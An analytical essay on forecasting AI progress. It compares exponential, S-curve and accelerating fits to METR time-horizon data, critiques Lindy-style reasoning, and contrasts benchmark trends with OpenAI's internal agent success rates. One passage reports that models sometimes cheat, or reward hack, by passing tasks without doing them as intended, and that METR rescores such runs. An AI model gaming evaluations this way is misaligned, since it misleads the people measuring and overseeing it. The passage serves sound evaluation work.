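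METR's simpler model avoids the problem by leaving out time horizons. It has eight parameters and directly estimates the share of AI research that AI systems can automate. Kwa assumes that this share follows an S-curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises, and that people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Research labour becomes twice as productive if AI can do half of the work, and a hundred times as productive if it can do 99%. The model rules out super-exponential growth unless its inputs grow that way, but its median date for 99% automation is still about 2032. Efficiency grows more slowly than an exponential in these simulations, but in most of them it rises at least a thousandfold by 2035.

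Kwa wrote the model in about 15 hours and describes its parameter values as educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone could test it against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The date of 2032 is therefore no more certain than the dates it replaces. But a forecast can arrive at an early date without assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last, and someone who rejects the *AI 2027* curve still has to estimate how fast automation will spread.

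## Which curve the time-horizon data support

An exponential fitted METR's 2025 data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and one model from the middle of the record shows most of the reason. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. METR's data place GPT-3.5 in March 2022, halfway between those dates, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its horizon as about 30 seconds.

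A straight line through the time horizons of GPT-2 and o3 gives 55 minutes for March 2022, which is 110 times the actual figure of about 30 seconds. An exponential through the same two points gives √(2 × 6,600) seconds, or just under 2 minutes, about four times too long. The simplest hyperbola, a constant divided by the time left until some final date, gives 4 seconds, more than seven times too short. To rise 3,300-fold between the two models, it would also have to reach infinity less than a day after o3's release.

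The failure of that hyperbola doesn't rule out every curve that reaches infinity. The shrinking-doublings curve that titotal fitted also reaches infinity, and it followed METR's measurements closely.

### What an R² of 0.98 shows

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives an R² of 0.98 for METR's exponential. R² is the share of the variation in measurements that a fitted curve accounts for. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an R² of 1 would mean that every model lay exactly on the line.

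A curve that is clearly not exponential can also produce an R² of 0.98. For example, a horizon that has doubled t + t²/6 times after t years starts out doubling once a year and is doubling three times a year after six years. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of its seven yearly values, from year 0 to year 6, has an R² of 0.98.

| Year | Accelerating curve | One exponential | Two joined exponentials |
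|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 12.0 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 18.7 | 15.2 | 16.9 |

The table counts doublings since the start, and year 8 is a forecast. The single exponential is too low at both ends of the record and too high in the middle, as a straight line fitted to an upward-bending curve always is. R² doesn't depend on the order of the errors, and it is high here because the errors, typically a factor of 1.5, are small compared with a rise of twelve doublings. By year 8 the single exponential is too low by a factor of 11.

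Kwa and colleagues found weak evidence of acceleration. The newest model, o3, lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). If the trend had not changed, a given model would land that far from the line less than 1% of the time. But with twelve models, the probability that at least one would land that far out by chance is about 7%.

A close fit also does not establish what the numbers measure. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample and that METR's tasks are contrived. The tasks require no cooperation, for example, and few of them penalize mistakes.

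Kwa and colleagues tested whether progress differs on messier tasks by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both kinds, with no plateau on the messier ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, horizons doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Naam uses OpenAI's internal figures to reach the opposite conclusion. He writes that the length of research task OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short record, but a difference in growth rate matters more for the shape of the curve than a difference in level.

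### Later start dates and the bend in the line

METR's doubling time falls from 196 days when the fit starts in 2019 to 131 days when it starts in 2023 and 89 days when it starts in 2024. The doubling time for the accelerating curve in the table also falls, from 6 months in a fit to all seven years to 5.1 months in a fit from year 2 and 4.5 months in a fit from year 4. A straight line fitted to points that bend upwards has roughly the slope of the curve in the middle of the period. A later start moves the middle to a time of faster growth, so the fitted doubling time is shorter.

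Later start dates also leave fewer models to fit. If models arrive at a regular rate, halving the period makes the estimated slope about 2.8 times as uncertain. An analyst who tries several start dates and reports the steepest line will exaggerate the acceleration, because noise sometimes makes a recent stretch look steeper than it is.

The last column of the table shows a different history, in which growth is exponential with a doubling time of 8.2 months for three years and 4.7 months for the next three. This curve stays within 20% of the accelerating one throughout the six years. Time-horizon measurements are far too imprecise to detect a difference that small, so both curves fit. After that, the doubling time keeps shrinking on the accelerating curve but stays at 4.7 months on the other, and two years after the six-year period the curves differ by a factor of 3.3.

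The analysis *METR Time Horizons* favours two growth rates, with horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It links the faster rate to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeded. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while that spending is a small part of its computing budget, but once it is a large part, the spending can grow only about as fast as the budget. If this explanation is right, horizon growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, and forecasts that assumed the tenfold rate or faster would be too high.

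Lee's rounded figures for successive models show how uneven the record is.

| From | To | Time between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 30 seconds | GPT-4, 4 minutes | 12 months | 4.0 months |
| GPT-4, 4 minutes | o1, 40 minutes | 21 months | 6.3 months |
| o1, 40 minutes | GPT-5, 3 hours | 8 months | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5, 3 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 6 months | 3.0 months |

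The time-horizon data show steady acceleration if the series starts with GPT-4, but a slow period in the middle if it starts with GPT-3.5. The slow period is odd because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so models should have crossed that range quickly. The faster growth since o1 therefore can't be a side effect of the small differences in difficulty within that range.

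The choice of tasks changes the slope too. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 without any new models. The line became steeper because the estimates for earlier models dropped (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and those for later models rose (by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5).

### Why the newest measurements are the least certain

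METR's measurements are least precise for the newest models, which matter most for telling the curves apart. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee cites a warning from METR's David Rein that this figure is extremely noisy, and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

The width comes from a shortage of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In the simple version of METR's formula, a model with success rate p on tasks of length t has a horizon of

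h = t × p/(1 − p)

If the collection had only ten eight-hour tasks and nothing longer, the horizon would depend heavily on a few results:

| Successes out of ten | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3 hours |
| 6 | 12 hours |
| 8 | 32 hours |
| 9 | 72 hours |

METR's actual calculation uses every task, but when a model succeeds on almost all of the short ones, only its results on the longest tasks indicate where its limit is.

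Cheating, also called reward hacking, is another source of error. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR searches for such runs, has several people review them and changes the scores where necessary. The scoring rule can greatly change a capable model's measured horizon. If a model passes eight of the ten tasks but cheats on three of those eight, its horizon is 32 hours if the cheating counts as success, 8 hours if it counts as failure and 20 hours if those three tasks are left out. The highest figure is two doublings above the lowest, or almost nine months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

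As models get closer to solving the longest tasks in the collection, their estimated horizons also depend more on the statistical method. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fit from taking extreme values. The correction cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less, which made the trend slightly flatter.

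Errors in the human times can also affect the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's figures suggest. If one-minute tasks were timed correctly but an eight-hour task would really take a typical professional 16 hours, and the error grew evenly on a logarithmic scale between them, horizons would be growing about 11% faster than measured. The line would still be straight, since an error would have to set in at a particular length to create a false bend.

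METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows METR's rule of leaving models with such measurements out of its fits. The rule excludes unreliable numbers but creates a bias. If two new models both have a true horizon of 16 hours, and noise makes one measure 12 and the other 21, the rule keeps only the 12. As the rule affects more models, the end of the fitted line becomes too low, which can look like a slowdown.

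METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes longer tasks that make the top of the scale usable again. But METR estimated how long those tasks would take people, so the shape of the curve there now depends partly on how accurate those estimates are.

### The Wharton S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, published the most detailed case for a different curve in February 2026. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-curve:

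horizon = ceiling × σ(a × date + b)

The ceiling and the numbers a and b are estimated from the data. METR had considered an S-curve in its 2025 paper but put the midpoint, where growth in hours is fastest, far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

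Every horizon in their data was under three hours, so these figures must be in squared minutes. The square roots give typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The S-curve's advantage is much less impressive than it looks from the two numbers, because the fit squares errors measured in minutes, which gives long horizons far more weight. If the curve predicts 20 seconds for GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds, the error is 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared. If it misses GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10%, the error is 13.7 minutes, or 188 when squared. The 10% miss on GPT-5 therefore counts about 2,000 times as much as the tenfold miss on GPT-2. On a logarithmic scale, which METR used for its fitting, the tenfold miss would count almost 600 times as much as the 10% miss.

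A curve can therefore be very wrong about the early years and add almost nothing to the squared error. For example, an S-curve with round numbers, not the paper's own fit, might have a ceiling of 200 minutes, a midpoint in June 2025 and an early growth rate of 20% a month, continuously compounded. It would give a plausible 28 minutes for September 2024. For GPT-2 it would give 0.003 seconds, which is more than 600 times too short, but the squared error would be only about 0.001 square minutes. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on how horizons grew over the last year or two. They had grown by roughly similar amounts each month since OpenAI's o1-preview appeared in September 2024, and an S-curve can match that growth because its middle is nearly straight.

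METR's exponential is fitted to minimise errors in logarithms and the S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, so a comparison in minutes favours the S-curve. Neither way of weighing errors is wrong, and a planner who wants to be within an hour might prefer minutes. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in such different ways is not fair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

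### Base ability times reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a slowdown. They divide capability into the ability of a base model and the benefit of training it to reason step by step:

horizon = c × base × (1 + d × reasoning)

Here c and d are constants, and reasoning is zero for models without such training. If base ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve, growth in reasoning can keep the product rising after base ability levels off. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

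The researchers tried other shapes for the two parts, including exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials).

| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, both splines | 512 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The last row shows that these errors are weak evidence for one curve over another. Setting d to zero turns that row's model into METR's exponential, so with the right parameter values it could have matched or beaten METR's error of 340. Its error was far larger because the researchers fitted it to the success or failure of individual task attempts and then measured its error in minutes.

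A theorem in the paper covers a simplified case in which capability is the product of k S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × ... × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between midpoints. Well before its midpoint, each S-curve grows at a relative rate of almost 100% per unit of time. Well after it, the curve barely grows at all. These rates add in a product, so the product's rate is roughly the number of S-curves that have not yet reached their midpoints. With three S-curves and a gap of 4, it falls like this:

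| Time | Relative growth rate | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298% | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 4 | 248% | 0.0003% |
| 8 | 150% | 0.9% |
| 12 | 52% | 49% |
| 16 | 2% | 98% |

The theorem proves bounds for three periods. Before time zero, the product grows almost exactly like e^(kx), which is exponential. Between time zero and the last midpoint, it behaves like

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

whose logarithm is a parabola that flattens as it rises. After the last midpoint the product is always between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. Ge and colleagues describe the middle period as exponential growth with a shrinking base, which means that the doubling time keeps getting longer.

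The theorem can't predict when AI progress will level off, because nobody knows k, the number of technologies still to come. It also assumes all k technologies are growing exponentially from the start, including those nobody has invented yet. In the researchers' formula for reasoning, by contrast, the 1 in the bracket means that reasoning has no effect before it exists and then raises the horizon by some factor. If a new technology of that kind arrived every two years and each eventually multiplied the horizon by ten, horizons would grow by an average factor of 3.2 a year for as long as the technologies kept coming. The average trend would be exponential, even though each technology followed an S-curve.

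Ge and colleagues accept that the question is then whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to experts in the field. They call their assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply plausible but unproven. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

### What later models did to the S-curve

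An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which for the Wharton curve was 6 June 2025. METR gave horizons of 110 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, which were released on either side of that date, so the curve's ceiling must have been roughly four hours.

METR had already published a longer horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to its tracker on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. METR's estimate was 320 minutes on the revised tasks, or about 290 on the original ones. The paper's newest model dates from November. By early February METR had also estimated a horizon of about six hours for GPT-5.2, and later that month it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, a little over five hours, is above the S-curve's ceiling. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least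 16 hours.

These results refute the single S-curve with a midpoint in June 2025. The original exponential, starting from o3 and doubling every 207 days, was too low, at about five hours for February 2026. The model of base ability times reasoning stayed close to that exponential until July, so its forecast was also too low. In November, Newsroom America reported continued exponential growth for some capabilities, which is evidence against a plateau in the second half of 2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check.

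### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

The failure of one S-curve leaves open the possibility of another with a higher ceiling. A logistic curve follows the equation

relative growth rate = g × (1 − level/ceiling)

where g is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than it was at the start. The table shows the effect on a quantity that begins with a doubling time of four months.

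| Share of the ceiling | Relative growth rate | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99g | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 0.90g | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 0.75g | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 0.50g | 8.0 months |
| 90% | 0.10g | 40 months |

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, about a fifth either way, so a 10% slowdown would not be detectable. A logistic curve with an early doubling time of four months takes about 13 months to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to half. An exponential that kept doubling every four months from the same starting point would by then be at 90% of the ceiling, only 1.8 times as high. For a single model like Claude Opus 4.6, measurement error alone could hide a gap of that size. Measurements of a series of such models would eventually reveal the gap, but the growth rate would already have halved.

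METR gives the same reason for not relying on logistic fits, which is that small differences in data from the early part of the curve can lead to wildly different ceilings. For example, if three measurements are taken at equal intervals and the first two horizons are 1 hour and 2 hours, an exponential would put the third at exactly 4 hours. If the third is close to 4 hours but below it, exactly one logistic curve passes through all three points, and its ceiling is 4/(4 − third measurement) hours.

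| Third measurement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 3.8 hours | 20 hours |
| 3.9 hours | 40 hours |
| 3.98 hours | 200 hours |
| 4 hours | None (exponential) |
| 4.1 hours | None (infinite after about 3.5 more intervals) |

If the measured value is above 4 hours, the same equation has a negative "ceiling" and its solution reaches infinity at a definite date. A measurement error of 2.5% is therefore enough to make an exponential look like a curve with a 40-hour ceiling, if the measurement is too low, or like one that reaches infinity, if it is too high. More measurements would help, but even many measurements with errors of 20% or 30% could not determine the ceiling while the levels were still far below it.

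### Alexander's reply and the 22% figure

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the Wharton paper as his main example of a forecast that called the end of a trend too early. He agrees that no exponential lasts for ever. The world airspeed record, for example, rose through several generations of technology, such as propellers and turbojets, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. But he objects to people using this to predict a slowdown at the moment they are writing. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued.

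These cases show that experts can predict a plateau too early, but not how often they do, because Alexander chose cases where this had happened. A collection of trends that people had extended for too long would suggest that people predict plateaus too late.

He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand its causes, as epidemiologists do when they know how many people can still catch a disease. He recommends that people who don't understand the causes use Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives seven years so far, so he expects about seven more, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

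The 22% comes from treating today as a random moment in the trend's life. Let u be the share of its life that has passed, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The whole life is then 7/u years. It ends within two years if 7/u is less than 9, so u must be greater than 7/9, which has a probability of 2/9, or 22%. In general, a trend of age A ends within x years with probability

x/(A + x)

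This probability is one half at x = 7, so the trend's median remaining duration is seven years. The same rule gives a 59% chance that the trend ends within ten years, so it is a poor argument for extending the curve that far.

Alexander states the rule in terms of an average as well as a median, but with this formula the average remaining life is infinite, because very long lives are too common. If the average is instead seven years and the distribution is still Pareto, the chance of surviving another two years is (7/9)², or 60%, so the chance of an end within two years rises to 40%. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

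The starting date matters even more. Alexander says a trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape. If horizons began to grow faster in 2024, as *METR Time Horizons* argues, the current trend was only about two years old when he wrote.

| Assumption | Chance that the trend changes within two years |
|---|---|
| Began in 2017, median | 18% |
| Began in 2019, median | 22% |
| Began in 2019, average | 40% |
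| Began in 2024, median | 50% |

Today may not be a random moment either. Alexander compares observing the trend now to walking past a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago, but the time a walker arrives has nothing to do with the geyser. People began to study time horizons closely once AI systems had become useful and companies were spending enormous sums on them. If high spending also eventually ends the trend, people will tend to ask how long it will last when it is already near its end, and the rule will overestimate the time remaining.

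The rule also doesn't predict which way a trend will change. A steady exponential ends if its growth rate rises or if it plateaus, so the 22% includes the chance that progress speeds up.

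## How short-term projections go wrong

### Reading a trend from one jump

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores rose in a nearly straight line until April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, estimated from Anthropic's chart that the new model had gained about 8 points, which had previously taken about six months. Anthropic had compared the growth rates before and after a break in the trend, and the result depended heavily on where it put the break.

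| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The newsletter used the larger ratio to estimate Mythos Preview's time horizon. Horizons had been doubling about every three months, so progress 4.28 times as fast would mean a doubling time of 0.7 months. Two months would then contain 2/0.7 = 2.86 doublings. Starting from the 12 hours METR gave for Opus 4.6, this gives 12 × 2^2.86 = 87 hours. The newsletter also considered a scenario of one doubling a month, in which seven more doublings would take the horizon to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. It called this scenario unlikely and said the jump was probably an outlier.

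The same jump can produce much lower figures. At the old rate, 8 points is six months of progress, or two doublings, which gives 48 hours. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index, which gives 36 hours. The starting figure is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and applying 2.86 doublings to those endpoints gives 38 and 479 hours.

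METR later estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 87-hour figure is above that interval, but measurements in this range are too unreliable to rule it out. Horizons at 80% success are shorter and so easier to measure, and Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks still leave plenty of headroom at that level. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Since 50% horizons have usually been four to six times as long as 80% horizons, this suggests a 50% horizon of 16 to 24 hours, at most twice that of Opus 4.6. This check is only partly independent of METR's 50% estimate, because METR derives both horizons from the same fitted curve.

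Removing the newest model and fitting the trend again can expose this error. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's chart has no model after Opus 4.6, so the slope of 67.4 points a year disappears. The slope also depends on the announcement date. By simple division, a gain of 8 points in two months is 48 points a year, but it would have been 32 if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later. According to the newsletter, Anthropic may have announced Mythos Preview unusually early in its development because it did not plan to release the model.

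Later models provide a better test. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fell on the old trend, but it was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score couldn't establish the trend for the best models. In its study at Anthropic, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That is close to Anthropic's ratio of 1.86 from the earlier break, and less than half of 4.28. In November, according to Naam, Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. In the newsletter's monthly-doubling scenario, the horizon would have reached about 11,000 hours by then, roughly 300 times as long.

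It is unclear how much of Anthropic's progress was a single jump. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of the scores and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted the data quite well. That rate would be about 25 points a year, compared with 29 on METR's reading. After a year the two forecasts differ by 4 points, which is less than one doubling on Naam's rule of thumb. If growth did not speed up after the jump, the forecast would be almost three doublings below METR's, but dprkay accepts that METR's evidence counts against this possibility.

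A similar dispute arose over OpenAI. In November METR charted the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict text, and found that it improved faster from about March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the forum user gw, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have discussed it.

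A backlog like this makes a trend look steep if the fit starts at the bend. Suppose researchers steadily produce improvements worth 10 points a year, but their company releases none of them for two years and then all of them over the next six months. Its models gain 25 points in those six months, a rate of 50 points a year, but the rate is only 10 a year if the two quiet years are included. The fit should therefore begin before any unusually slow stretch.

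### Giving one number without a range

METR's three doubling times imply that horizons grow by a factor of 3.6, 7 or 17 a year. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so the forecast for February 2027 is 43, 84 or 204 hours. A forecaster who reports only one of these numbers hides a choice that changes the forecast almost fivefold. The next table adds the error in the starting measurement.

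| True horizon of Opus 4.6 | Growth of 3.6 times | Growth of 7 times | Growth of 17 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 19 hours | 37 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 hours | 43 hours | 84 hours | 204 hours |
| 66 hours | 238 hours | 462 hours | 1,122 hours |

The corners of the table exaggerate the uncertainty, because both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If the errors are independent, their widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. The starting interval extends about 1.82 doublings either side of its middle, and the range of growth rates about 1.12. Together they give √(1.82² + 1.12²) = 2.14 doublings, or a factor of 4.4 either way. The middle of the table's full range, on a logarithmic scale, is 146 hours, so the combined range is about 33 to 640 hours. That is anything from less than a week of full-time work to four months. (The calculation treats the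 three growth rates as if they spanned a 95% interval, which is a judgement.)

Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for November would fall inside that range, although Cotra had decided by March that her forecast was too conservative. His estimate comes from converting an index, not from direct measurement, so it can't settle whether her forecast or her correction was better.

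Ranges also let readers check a forecaster's record. About 60% of outcomes should fall between the forecaster's 20th and 80th percentiles. If only 30% do, the ranges are too narrow, and if 95% do, they are too wide. A single-number forecast is almost always off by some amount, and that error alone doesn't show whether the forecaster was overconfident.

### Carrying a benchmark trend over to real work

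Naam's November 2026 post compares benchmark-based forecasts with two companies' records of their own AI use. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from index scores and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. By his figures, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks agents can complete by a factor of more than 100. He concludes that the gap is growing.

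The 16-minute figure is already generous, because Naam raised it above what OpenAI's data directly imply to allow for faulty tools and for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. The Google figure covers a single period, so it can't be used to measure growth.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric means of the limits of each range), each month's two success rates are enough to find h and β in METR's formula for that month.

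| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| β (how steeply success falls with length) | 1.00 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The calculation reproduces Naam's figure of 16 minutes, although he used more data and made adjustments. It also shows that his conclusion depends heavily on the 80% standard. On OpenAI's own work, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not far from METR's benchmark trend, while the horizon at 80% hardly grew.

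The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. If October's 35% had been 33%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change. But the 80% horizon could plausibly lag, because raising it requires agents to improve at the kinds of work they are worst at. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code for running finished models. If agents always failed at one task in five, regardless of length, their overall success rate could never exceed 80%, however much they improved at the rest.

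Part of the gap in level comes from whose working time defines the length of a task. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume people who know its code, the same job could be longer on METR's scale by the same factor. At 50% success, Todd's 30 to 40 hours is 14 to 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table, so the difference in human times could explain the whole gap. At 80%, it would leave a factor of about 2 to 7 unexplained. Naam puts the difference at up to tenfold and considers it too small to explain his figures.

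According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI warns that its staff may also have given agents different work as the models improved. For example, agents might succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and staff might give them four easy tasks for every hard one. Overall success is then 50%. If the rates improve to 75% and 25% but half the tasks are now hard, overall success is still 50%, which hides the progress. If staff instead avoid giving agents work they expect to go wrong, the records overstate what the agents could do across the whole job.

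OpenAI's staff evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Hypothetical answers from 101 employees are weak evidence of productivity, but a short 80% horizon doesn't mean that agents contribute little, because a researcher who can quickly spot a bad result may benefit from an agent that fails half the time.

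Hanania cites Naam's comparison to support his view that charts of AI progress can mislead. METR's own November update supports part of the argument. Newsroom America reported that models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters that he wasn't surprised and that a fuller understanding needed much more work. One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which would let benchmark scores improve faster than performance on other work. Naam also credits the *AI 2027* forecasters with warning that benchmark and real-world times could differ a lot.

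Comparing a benchmark's growth rate with that of performance on real work over the same months tests whether the benchmark trend carries over. If the gap between the two stays constant, it only delays the forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 22 months at METR's rate of 131 days per doubling. If performance on real work doubles every 19 months, as the 80% figures suggest, those five doublings take about eight years. Seven months of data from one company are too little to tell which rate will last.

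### Treating "no exponential lasts" as a date

The opposite mistake, which Alexander objected to, is to argue that this exponential is ending now because every exponential eventually ends. That argument would be flawed even if the Wharton S-curve had not failed, because it doesn't show when the growth will end.

The statement "no exponential lasts for ever" is true whether a trend ends next month or in twenty years, so it isn't evidence for any particular end date. Someone who starts with Alexander's estimate of a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years should still estimate 22% after hearing it. Evidence of an early end must be something that would be less likely if the trend were going to continue, such as several successive doublings that each took longer than the last.

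Physical and financial limits can at least set a latest date by which growth must slow. If the largest training run cost $1 billion today and spending grew 3.7 times a year, a run would cost $13.7 billion in two years and $693 billion in five. In nine years it would cost about $130 trillion, roughly what the world now produces in a year. Spending growth must therefore slow within nine years, and probably well before then, but this limit is little help in forecasting the next twelve months.

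*METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown and specifies its cause and timing, so the forecast can be tested. If reinforcement learning's share of computing power rises as expected and horizons still grow tenfold a year through 2027, the explanation is wrong.

### How far trend forecasts usually miss

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how well people could have predicted the cost of 53 technologies by extending past trends. They repeatedly picked a past date, forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because later data can't influence the forecast.

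In the model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. Shocks don't fade, so if a shortage raises the cost by 10% this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost. The forecaster takes the latest logarithm of the cost and adds the average past yearly change for each year ahead.

The error then has two independent sources. Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes in the record, and τ the number of years ahead being forecast.

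- New shocks accumulate between now and the forecast date. Each adds K² to the variance (the expected squared error), so they contribute τK².
- The average of m past changes is itself uncertain, with a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats that mistake in each of τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m.

Adding the two and taking the square root gives

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

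The first term accounts for most of the error in short forecasts, and the two terms are equal when a forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. In longer forecasts, most of the error comes from getting the growth rate wrong.

The formula also applies to time horizons, with doublings as the unit. On Lee's rounded figures, horizons doubled about 10.5 times in the 47 months between GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, or 2.7 times a year. The four steps in between were uneven, which implies yearly shocks of about 0.9 doublings. The next table shows the factor by which a forecast would typically be too high or too low, for the actual four-year record and for a hypothetical one four times as long.

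| Years ahead | Four-year record | Sixteen-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 4.9 |

Starting from 12 hours, the central forecast for one year ahead is 78 hours, with a 95% range of roughly 20 to 300. About a third of outcomes should miss the central forecast by more than a factor of two. Uncertainty about the starting level would widen the range further. A longer record barely improves a one-year forecast, because next year's shock can't be predicted from past data.

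Four intervals are too few for a good estimate of K, which adds another error. The follow-up study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 3 for a record of four yearly changes and 1.1 for one of twenty. The table therefore understates the error for the short record. Farmer and Lafond also found that yearly changes in real costs tend to resemble those of the year before, so errors build up faster than the simple formula predicts.

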